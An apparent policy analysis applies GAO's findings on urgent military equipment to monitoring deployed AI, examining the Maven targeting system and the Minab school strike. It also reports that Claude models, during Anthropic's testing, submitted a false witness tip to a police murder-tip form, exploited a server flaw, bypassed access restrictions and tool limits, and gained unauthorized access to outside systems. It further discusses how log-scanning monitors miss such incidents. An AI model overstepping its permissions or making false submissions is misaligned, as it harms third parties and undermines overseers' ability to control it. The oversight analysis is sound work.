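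These are the views of staff whose office had just been cut, and GAO's published findings include no case of a weapon reaching troops with an undocumented fault because of the cuts. The concern is still plausible, because a reviewer with too many programs has less time to question each test plan. The same reviewers would have to judge whether an urgent program under the office's oversight had an adequate plan for assessment in the field. In June 2026 the office was analyzing its workload and staffing in response to questions from Congress.

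## What the findings imply for monitoring AI after deployment

GAO has reviewed DOD's use of artificial intelligence (AI) several times since 2022, and parts of those reviews resemble its reports on urgent needs. GAO found that DOD did not have a complete list of its AI projects and had not decided which offices were responsible for what. However, GAO did not write its urgent-needs reports with AI in mind, so applying them to AI requires inference, which is weaker where software behaves differently from a truck or a radio.

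### What DOD's AI inventory counts

Congress required DOD to produce an initial inventory of its AI projects in 2021. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) puts the Navy's total at 215 projects, about 39 of which had procurement funding, which pays for finished products. Combatant commands and other defense organizations had about 125 projects, only eight of them with procurement funding. The Air Force had 80 and the Marine Corps 33.

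Procurement money supported about 18 percent of the Navy's projects and 6 percent of projects in the combatant commands and other organizations. Most of the other projects were presumably research, so a commander could not have used the inventory to find out which AI tools troops already had.

The count also left out classified projects and anything DOD paid for from its operations and maintenance accounts, which fund the daily running of the forces, because DOD could not yet track AI budgets in that much detail. The count may well have missed some of the systems most likely to be in use, including targeting software.

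GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines DOD's AI inventory, its AI strategies, and how its organizations work together. DOD agreed with all seven recommendations. Their status in August 2026 is shown below.

| Recommendation, shortened | Status | What DOD had done |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Implemented | Issued a new strategy in 2023 |
| Review the strategy periodically | Implemented | Described an annual review in 2024 guidance |
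| Plan the work on the inventory and AI budget data | Implemented | Wrote a high-level roadmap with completion dates |
| Define outcomes and performance indicators | Implemented | Set goals in 2023 and a process for indicators in 2024 |
| Plan a shared platform for developing AI | Implemented | Dropped the platform and adopted alternatives |
| Establish common terms | Implemented | Issued a memo in September 2023 |
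| Define roles and responsibilities | Open | Issued a charter for its chief AI office, but not the directive meant to follow it |

GAO closed the recommendation on the inventory because DOD had produced a plan, which is all that GAO had asked for. The closure does not establish that the inventory is now complete. Similarly, DOD has a process for choosing and reviewing performance indicators, but that does not mean it has recorded how well any particular system worked.

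The open recommendation addresses the problem that delayed feedback on urgent needs. In September 2024, DOD officials expected to publish the charter within weeks and a directive on each organization's role soon afterwards. In August 2025, DOD reorganized the office and ordered an update of the charter. Officials now estimate they will finish in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

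In a separate 2022 report, GAO said that AI requires continuous monitoring, unlike traditional software, which follows fixed instructions. In 2023, GAO found that DOD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, even though many of its organizations were already buying or using it. In its review of civilian agencies' AI inventories, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies but left out DOD because it had recently reported on that department separately.

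In January 2026, GAO reported on AI purchases across the federal government. Officials were concerned about how to monitor performance and about models that become less reliable over time. GAO also found that the agencies it spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. This resembles its 2011 finding that offices had information about urgent equipment but did not pass it on.

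These reviews mainly cover strategies, lists and purchasing. None was designed to measure how well a particular military AI system performed in the field.

### Four tests

GAO's findings on urgent needs suggest four questions to ask about any deployed AI system. GAO did not write them as a set, and the wording about versions was added to suit software.

1. **Is there a register of what is deployed, where, and in which version?** DOD could not reliably say which urgent requests had led to a delivery.
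2. **Does anyone measure the system's effect against its original purpose?** None of the three databases that GAO tested recorded whether equipment worked.
3. **Does a named party have a duty to report?** The commands and the services each told the Joint Staff in 2007 that feedback on joint equipment was the other's job.
4. **Is there a dated decision to keep, change or withdraw the system?** The Angel Fire aircraft stayed in the field for more than 18 months although officials knew they could not do everything the troops had asked.

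The register comes first because the others depend on it. But even a good register does not ensure the others, since an organization can know exactly what it has deployed without ever checking whether it works.

The tests overlap with GAO's own AI Accountability Framework, which has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The framework is broader than the tests and better suited to designing a whole program, but an outsider can answer each test by asking for a document. That document should record something that happened, such as a dated, completed assessment. A written rule would not be enough, as the missing assessments of counter-IED equipment showed.

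### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Later accounts put the number of children killed at about 120.

American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to carry out the attack. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude was part of Maven, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

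Press accounts trace the error to old intelligence. The New York Times (2026) found that the building had once been part of a military base and that a fence was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 it had a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, according to people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings.

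Reports differ on why nobody caught the mistake. According to a *Los Angeles Times* account relayed by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared as alerts in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

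Both accounts could be true, since a note about one building is different from a general alert that a file is old, but they would need different remedies. Connecting the databases would have helped with the lost note but done little about officials who could already see a warning and chose to proceed.

Reports also differ on the part AI played in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a different account. They cited outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).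 Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These positions are closer than they look. If the label was already wrong when it reached Maven, the software would have passed the error on even if it worked as designed. AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. To check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one team working nonstop would have less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have about 29 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish that it happened at Minab.

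### The tests applied to Maven

DOD knows that it uses Maven, so the first test is whether an investigator could find out which version of the software and which edition of the target list the planners had on February 28. Public accounts do not establish either, and DOD's first AI inventory excluded classified work. Even a supplier may not know how the military used its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

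On the second test, DOD has at least measured some of what Maven does. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers are too old to describe the system in 2026, because AI has improved a great deal since. They also measure the wrong thing for this case, because software can correctly recognize a building in an image and still carry a label for it that is ten years out of date.

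A targeting system is meant to find lawful military targets, but the number of targets it produces in a day measures only its speed. GAO's 2012 delivery times had the same limitation, since they showed only how quickly equipment arrived. A better measure would be the share of targets that turn out to have been correctly identified.

DOD could estimate that share without checking every strike. Suppose analysts pick 100 targets at random from a list of 1,000, examine recent images of each, and find that 3 were wrongly labeled. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8 percent. Although the estimate is imprecise, commanders would know that the list probably contained between 10 and 80 errors and could decide whether to slow down.

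Early answers about who had to report were not encouraging. When journalists asked the Secretary of Defense's office whether AI had a role, it referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation. In July, an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site.

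An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded its findings on July 13, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On September 20, almost seven months after the strike, Erfan still described the review as unreleased.

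A special investigation after a disaster is a poor substitute for routine reporting, because it starts only when the harm is too large to miss and examines one target out of thousands. There can be good reasons to keep parts of a military investigation secret, and DOD may have acted on the findings internally. But while the findings remain unpublished, Congress and other outsiders cannot apply the fourth test and judge whether decisions about keeping or changing Maven took them into account.

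### Anthropic's false police tip

The civilian case did much less harm and is much better documented. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites during testing and internal work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

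The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had set to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), they did not forbid it to submit forms. The dates in that article and in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) give this sequence:

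- **July 18:** The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. The website marks it as spam, and it never reaches investigators.
- **September 28:** Anthropic discovers it, 72 days later.
- **October 7:** Anthropic notifies the police, 9 days after the discovery.
- **October 8:** The company and the police meet.
- **October 9:** Anthropic publishes its report.

The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said it lasted two months. The time from the tip to the notification was 81 days, and detection took nearly nine-tenths of that. A rule requiring faster notification would have saved at most 9 days.

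Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip until Anthropic told them about it, and that they then found it in the website's records. That record is useful confirmation, because the account of the incident otherwise comes from Anthropic.

This was the developer's own test, so it is not a typical example of monitoring a product that customers use. It should have been easier to monitor, because Anthropic chose the task, ran the model and owned the logs.

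### What the logs did and did not reveal

Another Anthropic investigation from the same period shows why it can take so long to find an incident in the logs. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

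The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude itself reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

People could not have done the second stage without a model. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read 9.2 million transcripts. Using a model to read them is therefore sensible, but somebody still has to check how much it misses.

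Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble undiscovered incidents. Planting a few hundred made-up incidents of different kinds in the transcripts and counting how many the search flags would be a stronger check.

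A search can also miss problems it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic published those results on September 9 and discovered the police tip on September 28. The earlier search was for break-ins, so a politely worded form on a public website would not necessarily have stood out.

### How the two cases compare

The following table sets both cases beside the urgent equipment that GAO reviewed.

| Test | Urgent equipment, 2010 and 2011 | Maven | Claude Haiku 4.5 and the police tip |
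|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Unreliable delivery records | First DOD inventory omitted classified work | Model, time and website known |
| Effect against purpose | Missing from the databases | Old accuracy figures, unpublished strike findings | Police records confirm that the tip went nowhere |
| Named party with a duty to report | Disputed for joint equipment | DOD-wide guidance on AI roles unfinished | The developer reported, after 81 days |
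| Dated decision | Deadlines in some organizations | Not possible to judge from outside | Test process shut down, internet access suspended |

Anthropic does best on the last test. After the discovery, it shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Setting a condition instead of a date may be better if somebody checks whether the company has met it. Without a deadline for that check, a temporary measure can last indefinitely or end without an announcement.

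The comparison between the two organizations is unfair because a company can publish details of a harmless form more easily than a military can publish details of a fatal strike in an ongoing war.

### Legal duties to monitor deployed AI

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed monitoring duties. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or policing, to collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. Organizations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious problems. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases.

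On paper, this meets the third test well. The Act also partly meets the first, because many high-risk systems must be listed in an EU database, and the fourth, because a provider must correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. It does not require anyone to decide periodically whether a compliant system is still worth keeping.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act would have applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date is therefore not a reliable guide to which rules bind a provider now. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including reporting serious incidents.

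The Act would not fit either case well even if both had happened in Europe. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It also defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so a tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the 15-day deadline would be counted from when the provider became aware of the incident. Anthropic told the police 9 days after it discovered the tip, so it would have met the deadline despite the 72 days before that.

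In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on federal agencies' AI, M-25-22 on buying it and M-25-21 on using it. M-25-21 requires agencies to keep monitoring "high-impact" systems, meaning those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so it would not cover most targeting software. A military AI tool that DOD bought as an urgent capability would instead fall under Instruction 5000.81, which requires an assessment after deployment but sets no deadline for it.

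In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to police themselves, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to ABC News. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. An auditor could apply all four tests if the company hands over its incident records and lets the auditor search some of the logs.

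### Where AI differs from combat equipment

In some respects, AI is easier to monitor than the comparison with urgently bought equipment suggests. Much of today's AI runs on central servers that people use over a network, so the servers can record every request without anyone filling in a form. For example, a server can automatically record that an AI tool failed to open a file, whereas a soldier had to report that the Razorback mower could not reach the bushes.

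A company can also change or withdraw hosted AI centrally. Anthropic could turn off internet access for all its internal tests at once, while the Marine Corps had to arrange to bring the Angel Fire aircraft home. Comparison groups are also easier to set up. A developer could give a new version to a random half of its customers for two weeks and compare the results, which DOD could hardly have done with armored vehicles already in short supply.

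AI is harder to monitor than military equipment in some respects. Developers often change a model or the software around it after release, so an assessment 90 days after fielding, as the military's 2012 rules required, could describe a version that no longer exists by the time anyone reads it. Suppose a hospital tests an AI note-taking tool in January and finds errors in 2 percent of notes. The developer updates the model in March, and complaints rise in April. The hospital cannot tell whether the update caused the problem unless it knows which version produced each note. Each significant update should probably prompt a new assessment, at least a shorter one.

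General-purpose models also lack an original requirement. A commander asked for mine rollers to set off mines, so testers knew what to measure. A chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will use it for, but the organization that adopts it usually has a purpose. A benefits office that buys a chatbot to shorten its telephone queues can measure the queues and check a sample of answers for accuracy. For open-ended AI, the second test therefore works better when applied to each important use than to the model as a whole.

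A more basic limitation is that logs record what the system did but seldom what happened next. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's records could show that the model had submitted a form, but only the police could establish that no detective had spent time on it. Similarly, a log of Maven's activity on February 28 could show a target labeled as military and an approved plan of attack without necessarily containing anything that looked wrong.

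Downloaded models are closest to the equipment GAO studied. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers because the developer has published its files. The developer receives no logs and cannot withdraw the copies. Only the organization running the model can keep a register, record the version and report problems, so a duty placed on the developer alone will miss most of what happens. Amodei's answer about Minab suggests that hosted models can present the same difficulty in secret work.

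### The burden of reporting

The work of monitoring often falls on users. A nurse or a caseworker asked to report on a new AI tool could object that there is no time, much as the combatant commands did in 2007. Detailed reporting would be harder for small companies than for large ones, and stored logs can contain private information about users. If the rules are burdensome enough, some useful systems will arrive late or not at all, which will harm people those systems would have helped.

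Most of the work the four tests require happens after deployment, so it need not delay a release. Keeping a list of systems and versions takes little work. An organization can collect technical data automatically and ask users only about things that they alone know, such as whether the tool helped. Three questions once a quarter would probably be enough for a low-risk office tool.

Checks that must come before an action are a more serious problem because they take time, but they can still be selective. Suppose 150 of 1,000 targets rest on intelligence more than two years old, and an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare old and recent images of each. Rechecking those 150 would take 75 hours, which 10 analysts could finish in a working day, while rechecking all 1,000 would take 500 hours. The selective check would have included a building that had been fenced off from its base a decade earlier,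 as long as the file recorded the information's age.

In a war, even one day may be too long to wait for some targets, such as a missile launcher that is about to fire, and a commander could reasonably exempt those. A building that has stood in the same place for years can usually wait. If CNN's sources are right, the people who skipped the warnings before Minab were saving time on a target of that second kind.
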